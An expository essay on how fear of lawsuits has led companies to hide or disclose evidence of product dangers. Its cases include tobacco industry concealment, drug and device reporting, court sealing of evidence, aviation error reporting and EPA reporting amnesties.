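The statistics on late reporting reveal little about the motive. A death can bring a lawsuit, a stronger warning and lost sales, and fear of any of these would lead companies to report deaths later than other events. Late device reports are concentrated among three manufacturers, which suggests that company practice also matters, since their competitors face lawsuits and FDA rules too. But those manufacturers may simply sell the most devices.

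### When the alarm is false

Drug companies often reply that early signs of danger turn out to be noise, much as Slavitt argued about rising claims for car parts. Suppose a company checks a drug for 20 unrelated side effects and treats a result as alarming if chance alone would produce it 5 percent of the time. A harmless drug would then have a 64 percent chance of raising at least one alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 percent reduces that chance to about 2 percent, but the company will also miss more real dangers.

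The case of the diabetes drug Avandia partly favors the companies. Andrews reports that the FDA sharply limited its use in 2010, after researchers had attributed some 47,000 heart attacks, strokes and heart failures to it. The agency lifted the limits in 2013 after deciding that the drug did not raise the risk to the heart. But GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle charges over several drugs, including that it had withheld safety data on Avandia. Lawsuits themselves spread a false alarm about Bendectin, a widely used and probably safe treatment for nausea, according to Kesselheim and Avorn. It left the market because of suits that relied on flawed science to blame it for birth defects.

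Kesselheim and Avorn argue that lawyers and their clients often serve as drug safety researchers "of last resort". In all eight of their cases, they found that litigation had revealed new data and influenced companies or regulators. But they chose drugs recently involved in litigation, so they cannot say how often lawsuits reveal nothing or mislead doctors. They also acknowledge that new trials and clinical experience were changing opinion at the same time. There is stronger evidence that lawsuits uncovered what companies had done than that they discovered the dangers. For example, Merck's trials had found the deaths on Vioxx, and the lawsuits revealed how the company had reported them.

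*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* reached a similar view from a different set of products, 15 drugs and one device with very serious side effects. It concluded that the FDA had overlooked the danger of ten of the 16 and that the manufacturers had hidden evidence of it. In one case, lawyers discovered in 2010 that a manufacturer had reported in 1993 that mice given its scanning agent, gadodiamide, developed tissue scarring. Because the study covered only products that proved harmful, it leaves out worrying mouse studies of products that did not.

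The possibility of a false alarm is a good reason to delay withdrawing a drug, but not to keep the figures from the FDA. The agency foresaw that fear of liability might stop companies from reporting side effects, so its rules let a company file a report and still deny that the drug was to blame (Law Journal Newsletters, 2013). An earlier article for lawyers, Law Journal Newsletters' *Practice Tip* (2006), advised companies to report promptly because failing to do so could expose them to more liability. Merck could have sent the FDA its statistician's count of 34 and 12 in July 2001 and still argued that the difference was due to chance.

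## What did tobacco companies do with what they knew?

Smokers began suing American cigarette makers in 1954, and for the next four decades the companies paid them nothing, whereas Merck and Eli Lilly eventually paid billions of dollars to settle suits over their medicines. Only one jury in that time awarded a smoker's family any money, $400,000 in 1988 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, and an appeals court overturned the award. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), in *Decades of Deceit*, explain that the companies won by making lawsuits ruinously expensive, resisting every request for documents and questioning trivial witnesses all over the country. In 1993, after ten years, the law firm behind the Cipollone case asked to withdraw from tobacco litigation.

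Most companies that face many suits over one product eventually find it cheaper to change the product and settle. Givelber (2005), in *Pure Smoke*, argues that cigarette makers could not do this, because they depended on a product they could not make safe. The legal scholar Richard Daynard told Maisonneuve (2010) that the companies "knew they could not pay for the harm they did". A rough calculation supports this. The US surgeon general estimated that smoking killed 390,000 Americans in 1985. If each death is valued at $200,000, the figure Ford used for a life in the 1970s, the total is $78 billion, more than twice what Americans spent on cigarettes that year.

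### Public doubt and private certainty

In January 1954, after experiments in which cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not harmful, and announced a joint research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. In a 1972 memo, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy of the previous twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

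The companies' own scientists had much less doubt. Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds (RJR), concluded in 1953 that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists visited the American companies and reported that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug.

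Ciresi and his co-authors, who represented Minnesota against the industry, argue that such papers would have changed the result of early trials. They are probably right about *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 1960 trial in which the judge felt sure that the jury had not accepted that smoking caused the smoker's cancer. RJR had Teague's survey in its files at the time. But the papers might have mattered less in later trials. In 1985, after studying potential jurors, RJR's lawyers concluded that no evidence would persuade a jury that smoking was harmless. Smokers still lost, because jurors thought the smokers had known the danger and could have quit. Federal law had required a warning on every pack since 1966, and the companies used the warning to argue that smokers knew as much as the companies did.

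By 1970, an internal paper was most dangerous for what it revealed about the company. That year David Hardy, a longtime defense lawyer for the industry, warned Brown & Williamson about employees who wrote that smoking was dangerous. Plaintiffs could use such statements to prove their case and win punitive damages, and Hardy expected the effect on a judge and jury to be "devastating".

### Why lawyers supervised the science

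At a meeting in American Tobacco's new laboratory in 1966, a company lawyer advised against studying disease. The lawyer said that if the company's scientists repeated the experiments on mice, a jury or Congress would take this as an admission that such experiments were meaningful. However much the company spent, its research would also look "paltry" beside the scale of cancer and heart disease. Its scientists would study the chemistry of smoke and leave the health effects to others. The lawyer also asked them to tell the legal team before using any technique that the industry had criticised.

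The law did not clearly support this advice. In 1961 a federal appeals court upheld a claim that Liggett, one of the smaller companies, was negligent in not testing its cigarettes adequately. Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, warned in 1964 that a failure to do research "could give rise to negligence charges". In the models of chosen ignorance, a negligence rule that punishes companies for not testing should make them test. But cigarette makers had little reason to fear that rule while they were winning every case. Wakeham also wrote that the industry's scientists had not been allowed to help with the problem "because of the liability suit situation".

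RJR ran animal experiments from 1965 to 1970 in a laboratory known as the "mouse house", then closed it and laid off the scientists. One of them told a newspaper that the company did not want to collect information that could harm it. Company officials said the Council for Tobacco Research could do the work more efficiently. A toxicologist hired by RJR's lawyers in 1985 to review the episode blamed poor management and overspending. The closure fits the advice lawyers were giving elsewhere in the industry, but all three explanations come from people with a reason to prefer them.

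Lawyers also influenced the research that did go ahead. In 1992 a federal judge, Lee Sarokin, found that the industry had hidden potentially damaging results under the label "special projects" and used legal privilege to keep them secret. He also wrote that the industry might be "the king of concealment". An appeals court then threw out the ruling on procedural grounds and took him off the case. In proposed findings for a later case, the US Department of Justice (2003) listed six companies that had approved research projects on their lawyers' recommendation. For *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, Guardino and Daynard later searched tobacco companies' files and found lawyers vetting in-house research and telling scientists not to publish damaging results.

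### Keeping records out of court

The companies often treated a study as legally privileged because a scientist had sent a copy to a lawyer, although that alone does not make it privileged. In Minnesota's suit, which began in 1994, they claimed privilege for more than 230,000 documents. RJR's claims included over 19,000 documents about research on smoking and health, roughly 40 percent of its total claims. For more than 6,800 documents, it told the court little more than that they concerned "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues".

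The court eventually ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of the documents, under an exception to legal privilege for communications that further a crime or fraud. That was only 17 percent of the documents they had claimed were privileged, and much of the rest was presumably real legal advice. But the 39,000 included scientific findings about the dangers of smoking, which the companies had kept out of earlier trials.

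Philip Morris moved some of its most sensitive research to INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne. A senior officer described the city as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Another executive wrote that the company had gone to great pains to avoid written contact with the laboratory, and that data should be sent through a Swiss affiliate. A handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, a director of research, listed steps including shipping all documents to Cologne and sending important letters to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. When Minnesota's lawyers asked about the note, Osdene invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination.

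Fear of discovery moved this research abroad but did not end it. In the 1980s Philip Morris routinely tested cigarette smoke on rodents in Cologne, according to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*. The company therefore knew more about its product than it would have under American Tobacco's approach, but the public learned no more. In 1997 the Minnesota court ruled that Philip Morris had to search its foreign affiliates' files.

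The companies also got rid of records. In 1980 an RJR lawyer, Samuel Witt, asked marketing staff whether their files held any "smoking guns", such as a memo suggesting that smokers would be wise to choose low-tar cigarettes. Witt gave the answer himself, "of course a firm no". Givelber interprets this as an instruction to purge the files, worded so that nobody could quote it later.

An Australian case tested whether a company may destroy documents before anyone sues. Rolah McCabe, a 51-year-old with lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's Australian company in 2001. The trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, found that the company had destroyed thousands of documents under a "document retention policy" to keep them from future plaintiffs. He struck out its defence, so the jury decided only the amount of damages and awarded her A$700,000.

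The Court of Appeal of Victoria reversed the ruling in December 2002, two months after McCabe died. It rejected the finding about the company's motives and held that a company may destroy documents before a suit begins, unless doing so amounts to an attempt to pervert the course of justice or contempt of court. Under that rule, a company that expects to be sued has a reason to destroy its records early. In 2006 Victoria made it a crime to destroy documents that are reasonably likely to be needed in a legal proceeding, if the aim is to keep them from being used there.

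The rules on keeping records are much stricter once a suit has begun, but the penalties for breaking them can still be small. In 1999 a federal judge ordered Philip Morris to preserve its records for the US government's case against it. The company kept deleting old emails every month for at least two years. In 2004 the judge fined it $2.75 million and barred at least 11 of its witnesses from testifying, but refused to tell the factfinder to assume the missing emails were damaging, according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2004).

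### Did lawyers stop a safer cigarette?

The most serious accusation against the industry's lawyers is that they kept a less dangerous cigarette off the market. From the 1950s, Liggett worked on Project XA, which added palladium to tobacco to reduce the harmful compounds in the smoke. Tar from the new cigarette produced far fewer tumours on mice. Liggett spent about $15 million and had begun stockpiling palladium for commercial production, according to SourceWatch's *Project XA*, but it dropped the project in the late 1970s.

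James Mold, the scientist who led the work, said Liggett was afraid of lawsuits. Selling the cigarette would show that the company took the cancer findings seriously, and smokers could ask why it had not sold one sooner. Liggett's former outside lawyer, Lawrence Meyer, gave a similar account as a witness for Washington State. He said rival companies feared "infinite liability" because a safe cigarette would amount to an admission that all the others were unsafe, according to *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*, a news report reprinted by the Media Awareness Project. The US government later alleged that Brown & Williamson had threatened to shut Liggett out of the companies' joint legal defence.

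The legal fear was reasonable. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would have given Liggett little protection, because plaintiffs can still use a later improvement to prove that a safer design was possible if the company denies this, as cigarette makers always had. A company that expected to pay future victims would have saved money by preventing their illnesses, but Liggett was paying victims nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that XA had raised the chance of losing to each of 100,000 past customers from zero to 5 percent, and that each could win $200,000. Selling XA would have added $1 billion to Liggett's expected damages without reducing what it expected to pay anyone else.

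Other explanations are also plausible. RJR, which tried putting palladium in a filter, said that selling such a cigarette would use up the world's supply of the metal within a year. Mold disagreed, and RJR's own lawyers noticed that the car industry's use of palladium seemed to support him. Liggett could hardly have advertised the benefit without inviting FDA regulation. Nobody had shown that the cigarette would prevent cancer in people, and Omni, a palladium cigarette sold years later, never became popular. Meyer's account also relies heavily on the role of Liggett's general counsel, a close friend who had died in 1985 and could not confirm it.

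RJR's launch of Premier in 1988 is the best evidence that fear of lawsuits was not always decisive. Premier heated tobacco instead of burning it, and RJR launched it despite the same risk that smokers would ask why it had not come sooner. RJR's lawyers had prepared an answer to that question. They also told sales staff never to call Premier safe, and the company advertised a "cleaner" smoke instead. Smokers disliked the taste, shipments fell 95 percent short of early forecasts, and RJR withdrew the product after four months.

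Smokers might not have been better off if the lawyers had allowed health claims. People who switched to low-tar cigarettes inhaled more deeply to get the same nicotine, so those cigarettes were no safer in practice. Public health groups opposed Premier too, and the American Medical Association wanted the FDA to regulate it as a drug. Givelber guesses that the restraint on advertising a supposedly safe cigarette did more good than harm, because the promise of safety might have kept some people from quitting.

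That argument does not apply to self-extinguishing cigarettes, which prevent house fires without encouraging anyone to smoke. A British American Tobacco document from 1983 records that the Tobacco Institute had decided not to work actively on them "for product liability reasons". Cost was another obstacle. RJR estimated in 1988 that changing its factories would cost $200 million to $300 million.

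### How the secrecy ended

In the 1980s a judge in the Cipollone case made the companies release thousands of pages of internal documents, but most of the important ones stayed secret. In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of the company's papers. In 1995 Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, testified that a company lawyer had cut material from the minutes of a scientific meeting.

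Mississippi and Minnesota also sued the industry in 1994 to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. The companies could not argue that these plaintiffs had chosen to smoke, and a state could sustain a long lawsuit much better than a small law firm could. The companies offered Minnesota only the documents they had already disclosed in other cases. Minnesota refused, and spent 16 months fighting for the indexes that the companies' lawyers had made of company files. RJR said its indexes had cost $90 million to compile. Brown & Williamson had handed over 1,350 pages in all its earlier litigation, but gave Minnesota more than four million. In total, the state obtained about 35 million pages.

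In 1997 Liggett, the smallest defendant, settled with Minnesota and gave up its claims of privilege. In April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to block the release of the other companies' privileged documents. In May, just before the jury was due to consider its verdict, the companies agreed to pay Minnesota $6.1 billion over 25 years and an insurer $469 million.

In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, in which the companies promised them $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, and required the companies to keep the documents from the lawsuits open to the public. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that litigation had released more than 47 million pages within about a decade.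 Researchers can compare the documents that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected with the rest, but not with those the companies destroyed.

The fullest judicial account came in August 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the US government in a 1,653-page opinion. She concluded that over about fifty years different companies had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, as quoted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009). An appeals court upheld the main parts of the ruling in 2009. The companies kept their past profits because an earlier appeals ruling had limited her to preventing future wrongdoing. Kessler also ordered them to publish corrections, which began to appear in 2017 after years of further appeals.

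Disclosure on this scale may not last. *Keep it a secret*, a 2024 analysis of leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate, suggests that both companies continued to exploit science for profit. The settlement had opened tobacco companies' old files, but outsiders needed a leak to see these newer ones.

### Prices and smoking after the settlement

The 1998 settlement tied the companies' payments to the number of cigarettes they sold in future, so it worked like a tax. Together with about $40 billion they had promised to four other states, it cost them almost $10 billion a year on average, or about 43 cents for each of the roughly 23 billion packs Americans were buying a year. On the day of the agreement, the largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack.

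Americans smoked about 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 and 435 billion in 1999, a fall of 6 percent. Smoking was already declining, so the settlement did not cause all of the fall. The economists Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon estimated in 2004 that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5 percent among people in between. Such estimates are uncertain because every state settled within about 18 months of the others, leaving no unaffected states for comparison, and because states were also raising their cigarette taxes.

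If the estimates are roughly right, the lawsuits prevented a lot of illness by making cigarettes more expensive. They did not make cigarettes safer, and the people who paid were mostly smokers, not the executives and shareholders who had benefited from the secrecy.

### Did lawsuits cause the secrecy?

The companies chose to deny the danger before lawsuits were a serious threat, and protecting sales gave them enough reason to do so. They published the Frank Statement in January 1954, and the first suits over lung cancer followed later that year. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, the public relations adviser behind the strategy, persuaded them to fund research that would create doubt and reassure smokers.

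Tobacco companies also denied that smoking caused disease in Britain, where smokers rarely sued and a person who lost a suit had to pay the winner's costs. But comparing Britain with the United States understates the influence of American lawsuits, because British American Tobacco was part of the same group as Brown & Williamson, and an admission in London could have become evidence in an American court. In May 1980, a secret paper at the British company proposed admitting that smoking was probably harmful to a small percentage of heavy smokers. It attributed the existing policy to "the severe constraint of the American legal position". RJR's chief scientist argued against the change, and the British company kept to its denial.

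Fear of lawsuits explains the way the companies hid bad results better than it explains their denials. A company worried only about sales would hide such results from the public, but it would not need to claim that they were legal advice, because customers, unlike courts, cannot demand to see its files. Regulators and Congress can also demand documents, and Kessler found that the companies had acted both to protect themselves in litigation and to avoid regulation. Witt was more specific in a 1980 talk, telling RJR's marketing staff that they could not tell customers the company had a solution to their health worries because of "product liability".

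Givelber concludes that the companies would have had strong reasons to deny the danger and limit research even if no smoker had been able to sue. The argument is convincing about the denial but less so about the research, because Wakeham's complaint and the 1966 meeting at American Tobacco are direct evidence that fear of lawsuits limited what scientists were allowed to study. The lawyer at that meeting was also worried about Congress, however.

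Philip Morris changed its position while smokers were still suing it. In 1997 it conceded that smoking was addictive under some definitions, and *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes its change of tactics to legal defeats and falling public support. By 2005 the company acknowledged on its website that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease. An admission could still have helped plaintiffs, but their lawyers now had millions of pages showing what the company had known, so it had much less to gain from denial.

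## What has brought hidden risks into the open?

Minnesota could afford a long legal fight for the tobacco companies' files, but few injured people could. An injured person's lawyers may read a company's files during discovery, but other customers learn what the files contain only if they enter the court record and the judge leaves them unsealed, or if someone leaks them.

### Evidence under seal

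American litigants once had to file the evidence they gave each other with the court, where anyone could read it. According to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s let lawyers exchange it privately. Companies had pushed for the change, which also spared court clerks from handling huge numbers of documents. Judges now usually order both sides to keep the material confidential. It can still become public if one side attaches it to a motion or uses it at trial, unless the judge seals it.

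In 1991 the law professor Arthur Miller wrote that no statistics showed whether court secrecy hid dangers from the public, and opponents of reform often cited him. Reuters reporters later tried to collect such figures. *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century* (Levine and Girion, 2019), their testimony to Congress, describes how the team used software to search the records of 3.2 million federal civil suits from 2006 to 2016. The team found that judges had let litigants seal material in at least 65 percent of the product liability cases.

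That figure could include harmless trade secrets, so the reporters also read the court dockets of 115 of the largest mass litigations over products from the previous 20 years. These covered nearly 250,000 suits. Reuters (2019) found information relevant to public health and safety under seal in 55 of the 115. Nearly every jurisdiction requires judges to explain why they seal information, but in 85 percent of these cases the judge gave no reason.

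The 55 is probably an undercount, because the reporters could identify sealed evidence only from public court papers that described it or from passages that had not been blacked out. But evidence can be relevant to safety without revealing anything new, and a regulator may already have had some of it. The reporters also chose the largest cases, so the proportion may differ in ordinary suits.

West Virginia's suit against Purdue shows why both sides in a case can agree to seal evidence. The state sued in 2001 and obtained company records showing that OxyContin often wore off before the promised 12 hours, and that sales staff answered doctors' complaints by recommending bigger doses. The judge, Booker Stephens, told Reuters he sealed the evidence because both sides asked him to. The state's chief deputy attorney general said it had agreed to secrecy to get the documents without a long fight.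 Purdue settled for $10 million in 2004, and at least 16 other judges also let litigants seal its records. The Los Angeles Times reported the contents in 2016 from leaked copies.

Reuters reports that 245,000 people died of opioid overdoses in those 12 years. Sealing can explain only some of those deaths, since many involved heroin and other drugs. Publicity might not have stopped Purdue. Its 2007 guilty plea showed doctors that the company had misled them about addiction, yet OxyContin sales passed $2 billion the following year.

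Remington's rifles are a better example of disclosure making a difference. Since the early 1980s, judges had sealed evidence about a trigger prone to misfiring. In 2014 a Missouri judge refused to do so, and the papers showed that the company had known about the defect since the late 1940s. Remington recalled the rifles afterwards, but by then nearly 200 people had died in accidental shootings blamed on the trigger. It is less clear that disclosure mattered in the case of General Motors' vehicle roofs. A Los Angeles judge released company records in 2004, and the federal government strengthened its roof standard in 2009, but other things could have prompted the change.

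Companies have argued that openness misleads people. Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) reports that a Ford lawyer told Congress in 1994 that untested allegations harm the public as well as the defendant. The retired lobbyist Al Cortese says a company's files remain private even when they are part of a public case. Plaintiffs' lawyers do pick out the worst pages, as Lilly complained about the Zyprexa documents, but sealing the rest of the file makes a misleading selection harder to correct.

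Texas and Florida adopted rules in 1990 that limit the sealing of evidence about dangers to the public. No published study appears to have compared disclosures or injuries in those states before and after the change. The Reuters count can't show the effect of these rules, because it covers federal courts, which mostly follow their own rules on sealing. Someone also has to invoke such laws. A plaintiff's lawyer must put the client first, and a fight over secrecy takes the client's time and money.

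A narrower exception lets lawyers show sealed evidence to a regulator. The federal car safety regulator, NHTSA, published guidance for judges on such exceptions in 2016. The next year it opened an investigation into Goodyear tyres on thousands of motor homes. It said the investigation was possible partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's claims and complaints data. The FDA has issued no such guidance and says its existing powers are sufficient. In 2010 a federal judge in Mississippi refused to let a lawyer send the FDA 21 documents about Purdue's marketing. Purdue says it gave the agency all or most of them anyway.

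Lawsuits can also open files that a government has kept private. The Drug Enforcement Administration held records of opioid sales across the United States, and newspapers fought to see them after they became evidence in the national opioid litigation. According to the records, one pharmacy in Mingo County, West Virginia, had handled more than 10 million pills. Nora Freeman Engstrom told Drugwatch's *Big Pharma Behind the Scenes* that uncovering information is probably the most important thing injury law does. But discovery reaches only records that a company wrote and kept, and usually only after somebody has been hurt.

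### Suing a company for its silence

Shareholders can sue a company for hiding bad news. The company's stock falls when the news comes out, and people who bought it beforehand claim that they overpaid. Suppose a company learns something that makes each share worth $5 less, and a million shares change hands every month. Nobody overpays if the company tells investors at once, but if it waits ten months, buyers will have overpaid by $50 million. Telling investors early therefore limits what the company can owe.

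*Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (American Accounting Association, 2019) describes a study by the economists Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei that tested whether companies respond to the threat of shareholder suits. In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states made these suits harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to show that managers had been deliberately reckless, while other courts accepted ordinary recklessness. Suits then fell by 50 percent more in those states than elsewhere.

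Houston and his colleagues matched 467 western companies with 467 similar companies in other states and counted how often each company forecast its earnings. Before the ruling, the two groups made about the same number of forecasts. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. The western companies were also about 6 percent less likely to make any forecast in a given year.

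The collapse in technology shares from 2000 hit California hard and might have made its companies more cautious about forecasting. But it cannot easily explain why companies in the western states became more likely to issue forecasts after the US Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007 that made suits there easier again. Houston and his colleagues also found fewer forecasts from Nevada companies after a 2001 change in state law. That test is weaker because, as the California law firm Allen Matkins pointed out, a state cannot change the rules for suits under federal securities law.

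The threat of shareholder suits made companies more open, while fear of product suits led GM's staff to avoid certain words and cigarette makers to disguise research as legal advice. The effects differed because the losses have different causes. Investors lose money because they lack information, and they can see the loss as soon as the share price falls. Someone with a tumour has been injured whether or not the manufacturer discloses what it knows, and may not learn the cause until it does.

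A product warning reduces future claims but can prompt claims from past customers, so the longer a company has sold a dangerous product, the more it can lose by admitting the danger. Suppose that a medicine has already injured 1,000 people and will injure 200 more unless its maker warns them. Each successful claim costs $100,000. Without a warning, 2 percent of all injured people will sue and win. With a warning, nobody else will be hurt, but 20 percent of the first 1,000 will sue and win. The company would pay $2.4 million if it stayed silent and $20 million if it warned. If it had warned when only 50 people had been injured, it would have paid $1 million.

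Penalising the missing warning itself can change this calculation. California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anybody can sue over a missing warning, even if they were not injured, and the business must prove that the exposure was too low to matter. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) cites an analysis by David Roe, a lawyer who helped write the law. Roe argued that it led Californian industries to reduce their use and release of these carcinogens significantly compared with the rest of the country. The law also encourages businesses to put up a warning whether or not there is much danger, because a sign is cheaper than a test or a lawsuit. Customers learn to ignore signs that appear everywhere.

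Companies also choose what to disclose based on what could get them sued, and shareholders can sue over false statements as well as omissions. *Do Managers Factor Litigation Risk into Their Environmental Disclosure Decisions?* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2023) examined what companies told investors after another company in their industry was sued over its environmental statements. Compared with companies in related industries, these companies talked relatively more about the future and less about their record. They were more likely to publish emissions targets and less likely to publish past emissions, which outsiders can check. The main analysis used only seven lawsuits, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the study shows how a company can appear more open while publishing less that anyone could prove wrong.

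Counting announcements can also mislead. Simmons (2018) describes a model by Iván Marinovic and Felipe Varas in which publishing good news has a downside for companies, for example because competitors learn from it. If investors believe that lawsuits force out bad news, they take silence as a good sign, and companies no longer need to publish their successes. Companies could therefore disclose more dangers while making fewer announcements in total. Houston and his colleagues found the opposite for earnings forecasts, but the model is a reason to look at what a company discloses as well as how often.

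### Reports that cannot be used against the person who reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

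The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and air traffic controllers to report errors. Many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA agrees not to use them to punish people. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

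NASA's system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. An earlier FAA experiment suggests that protecting people from punishment encourages them to report. In 1968 the agency promised not to punish people who reported near collisions. Reports rose sharply, then fell after the promise lapsed at the end of 1971. Nobody has measured how many accidents the NASA system has prevented, and the number of reports cannot show this, because a rise may mean more errors or more honesty. Most reports come from individuals describing a mistake in flight, and the system does nothing to reduce the damages claims an aircraft manufacturer faces over a faulty part.

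Medical device companies have much weaker protection for their reports. Federal law generally keeps a report by a hospital or doctor out of injury suits, but the FDA's rules for manufacturers state only that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. This weak protection could explain why the companies file many reports late, but so could fear of a recall. Congress went further for childhood vaccines. It moved most of the cost of injuries to a fund and made it a crime to hide safety records.

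Some hospitals have tried admitting mistakes before anyone sues. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating injuries to patients, telling them what it found, and offering compensation where its care was at fault. Allen Kachalia and his colleagues studied its records from 1995 to 2007. After the hospital fully adopted the programme, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The average monthly cost of liability fell by 59 percent.

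These results contradict the fear that admitting an error must cost more than hiding it. A patient who suspects a mistake may sue partly to find out what happened, and a hospital that explains itself removes that reason. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, so the programme may not be the only cause. The hospital also employs its doctors and insures itself, so it can decide alone to admit fault. Elsewhere, the surgeon, the hospital and their insurers may each want somebody else to take the blame.

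Kachalia and colleagues later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with others that had not. Claims or legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not worsen at any. The two studies give good evidence that hospitals can disclose errors without paying more. They do not show that patients suffered fewer injuries, which was the purpose of learning from the errors.

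Companies that pollute face a similar choice about whether to inspect themselves. An environmental audit can reveal a violation and create evidence for a fine or a lawsuit. Oregon passed a law in 1993 that made such audits privileged, and more than 20 states followed with a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. A privilege keeps the audit report out of court even if the company tells nobody what it found, while immunity normally requires the company to report the violation and fix it.

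A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that these laws had led companies to audit more. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the state privileges and offered lower penalties instead. Under its 1995 policy, EPA waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company meets nine conditions, including finding the problem voluntarily and disclosing it promptly. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. For example, a company that saved $80,000 by not installing filters and faced a further $200,000 for the seriousness of the violation might pay only the $80,000.

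Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied which facilities came forward under this policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken action against them, or if their state gave them immunity for what they disclosed. A company has more to gain from a promise of leniency if it expects to be caught.

### An amnesty for withheld studies

Since 1977 American chemical companies have had to tell the EPA immediately if they learn that a substance may present a substantial risk to health or the environment. By the end of the 1980s many companies held studies they had not reported. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so withholding one study for a year could in theory cost a company $9 million. Companies told the agency that such penalties discouraged them from searching their files.

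EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) let chemical companies settle past failures to report evidence of risk. A company that joined by May 1991 had to search its files and hand over every reportable study by the end of October. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. The agency warned that it would pursue companies that didn't join.

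The limit mattered most to the companies that had withheld the most studies. At $6,000 each, a company reached it with its 167th study and paid nothing for any after that. A company that had withheld 500 studies therefore had no financial reason to stop at 200. It also had a reason to hand over all of them, because the normal penalties still applied to any reportable study it kept back.

Under the amnesty, companies gave EPA 11,000 studies, four times as many as it had received in the previous fifteen years, according to Wagner. By 1996 EPA had settled with 123 companies. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the total number of such reports since 1977 at over 20,000, so the amnesty may have produced about half of them.

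Some companies may honestly have believed that they did not have to report these studies. The agency complained that companies had weighed each result against other evidence and discounted it, although the law required them to report a worrying animal study without waiting for proof. The number of studies does not show how many revealed a danger that the agency then acted on.

The amnesty settled only the government's claims for late reporting. Injured people could still sue, and the public could read the studies except for the parts that a company had justified as confidential. Companies joined anyway, which suggests that they had withheld these studies more from fear of the regulator's fines than from fear of private lawsuits. They may also have considered most of the studies too weak to help a plaintiff.

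DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, shows that companies may still withhold information during an amnesty. The company had learned by 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby, but it did not report this to the agency in 1991 or for years afterwards. According to the *EPA PFAS Timeline* by the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, the lawyer Rob Bilott gave the agency internal DuPont documents in 2001. He had obtained them while suing the company for a farmer whose cattle had died.

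DuPont then sent the agency 41 boxes of material during settlement talks in 2004 and 2005. The government already had most of it, but EPA found three more studies that the company should have reported. DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay $16.5 million over failures to report information from as early as 1981, according to WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical*. The sum included $10.25 million in fines, more than ten times the most DuPont could have paid under the amnesty. Discovery in one farmer's lawsuit had exposed information that DuPont did not disclose under the nationwide amnesty.

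The EPA repeated the approach with other reporting duties. Factories must publish how much of certain chemicals they release, but many had left out nitrates. According to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*, nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and pay a total of $1.4 million, about $2,400 per company. The share of nitrate releases that companies reported rose from 60 to 98 percent, adding 420 million pounds to the public record. The EPA could not calculate a similar percentage for its amnesty for studies, because it could not know how many studies existed.

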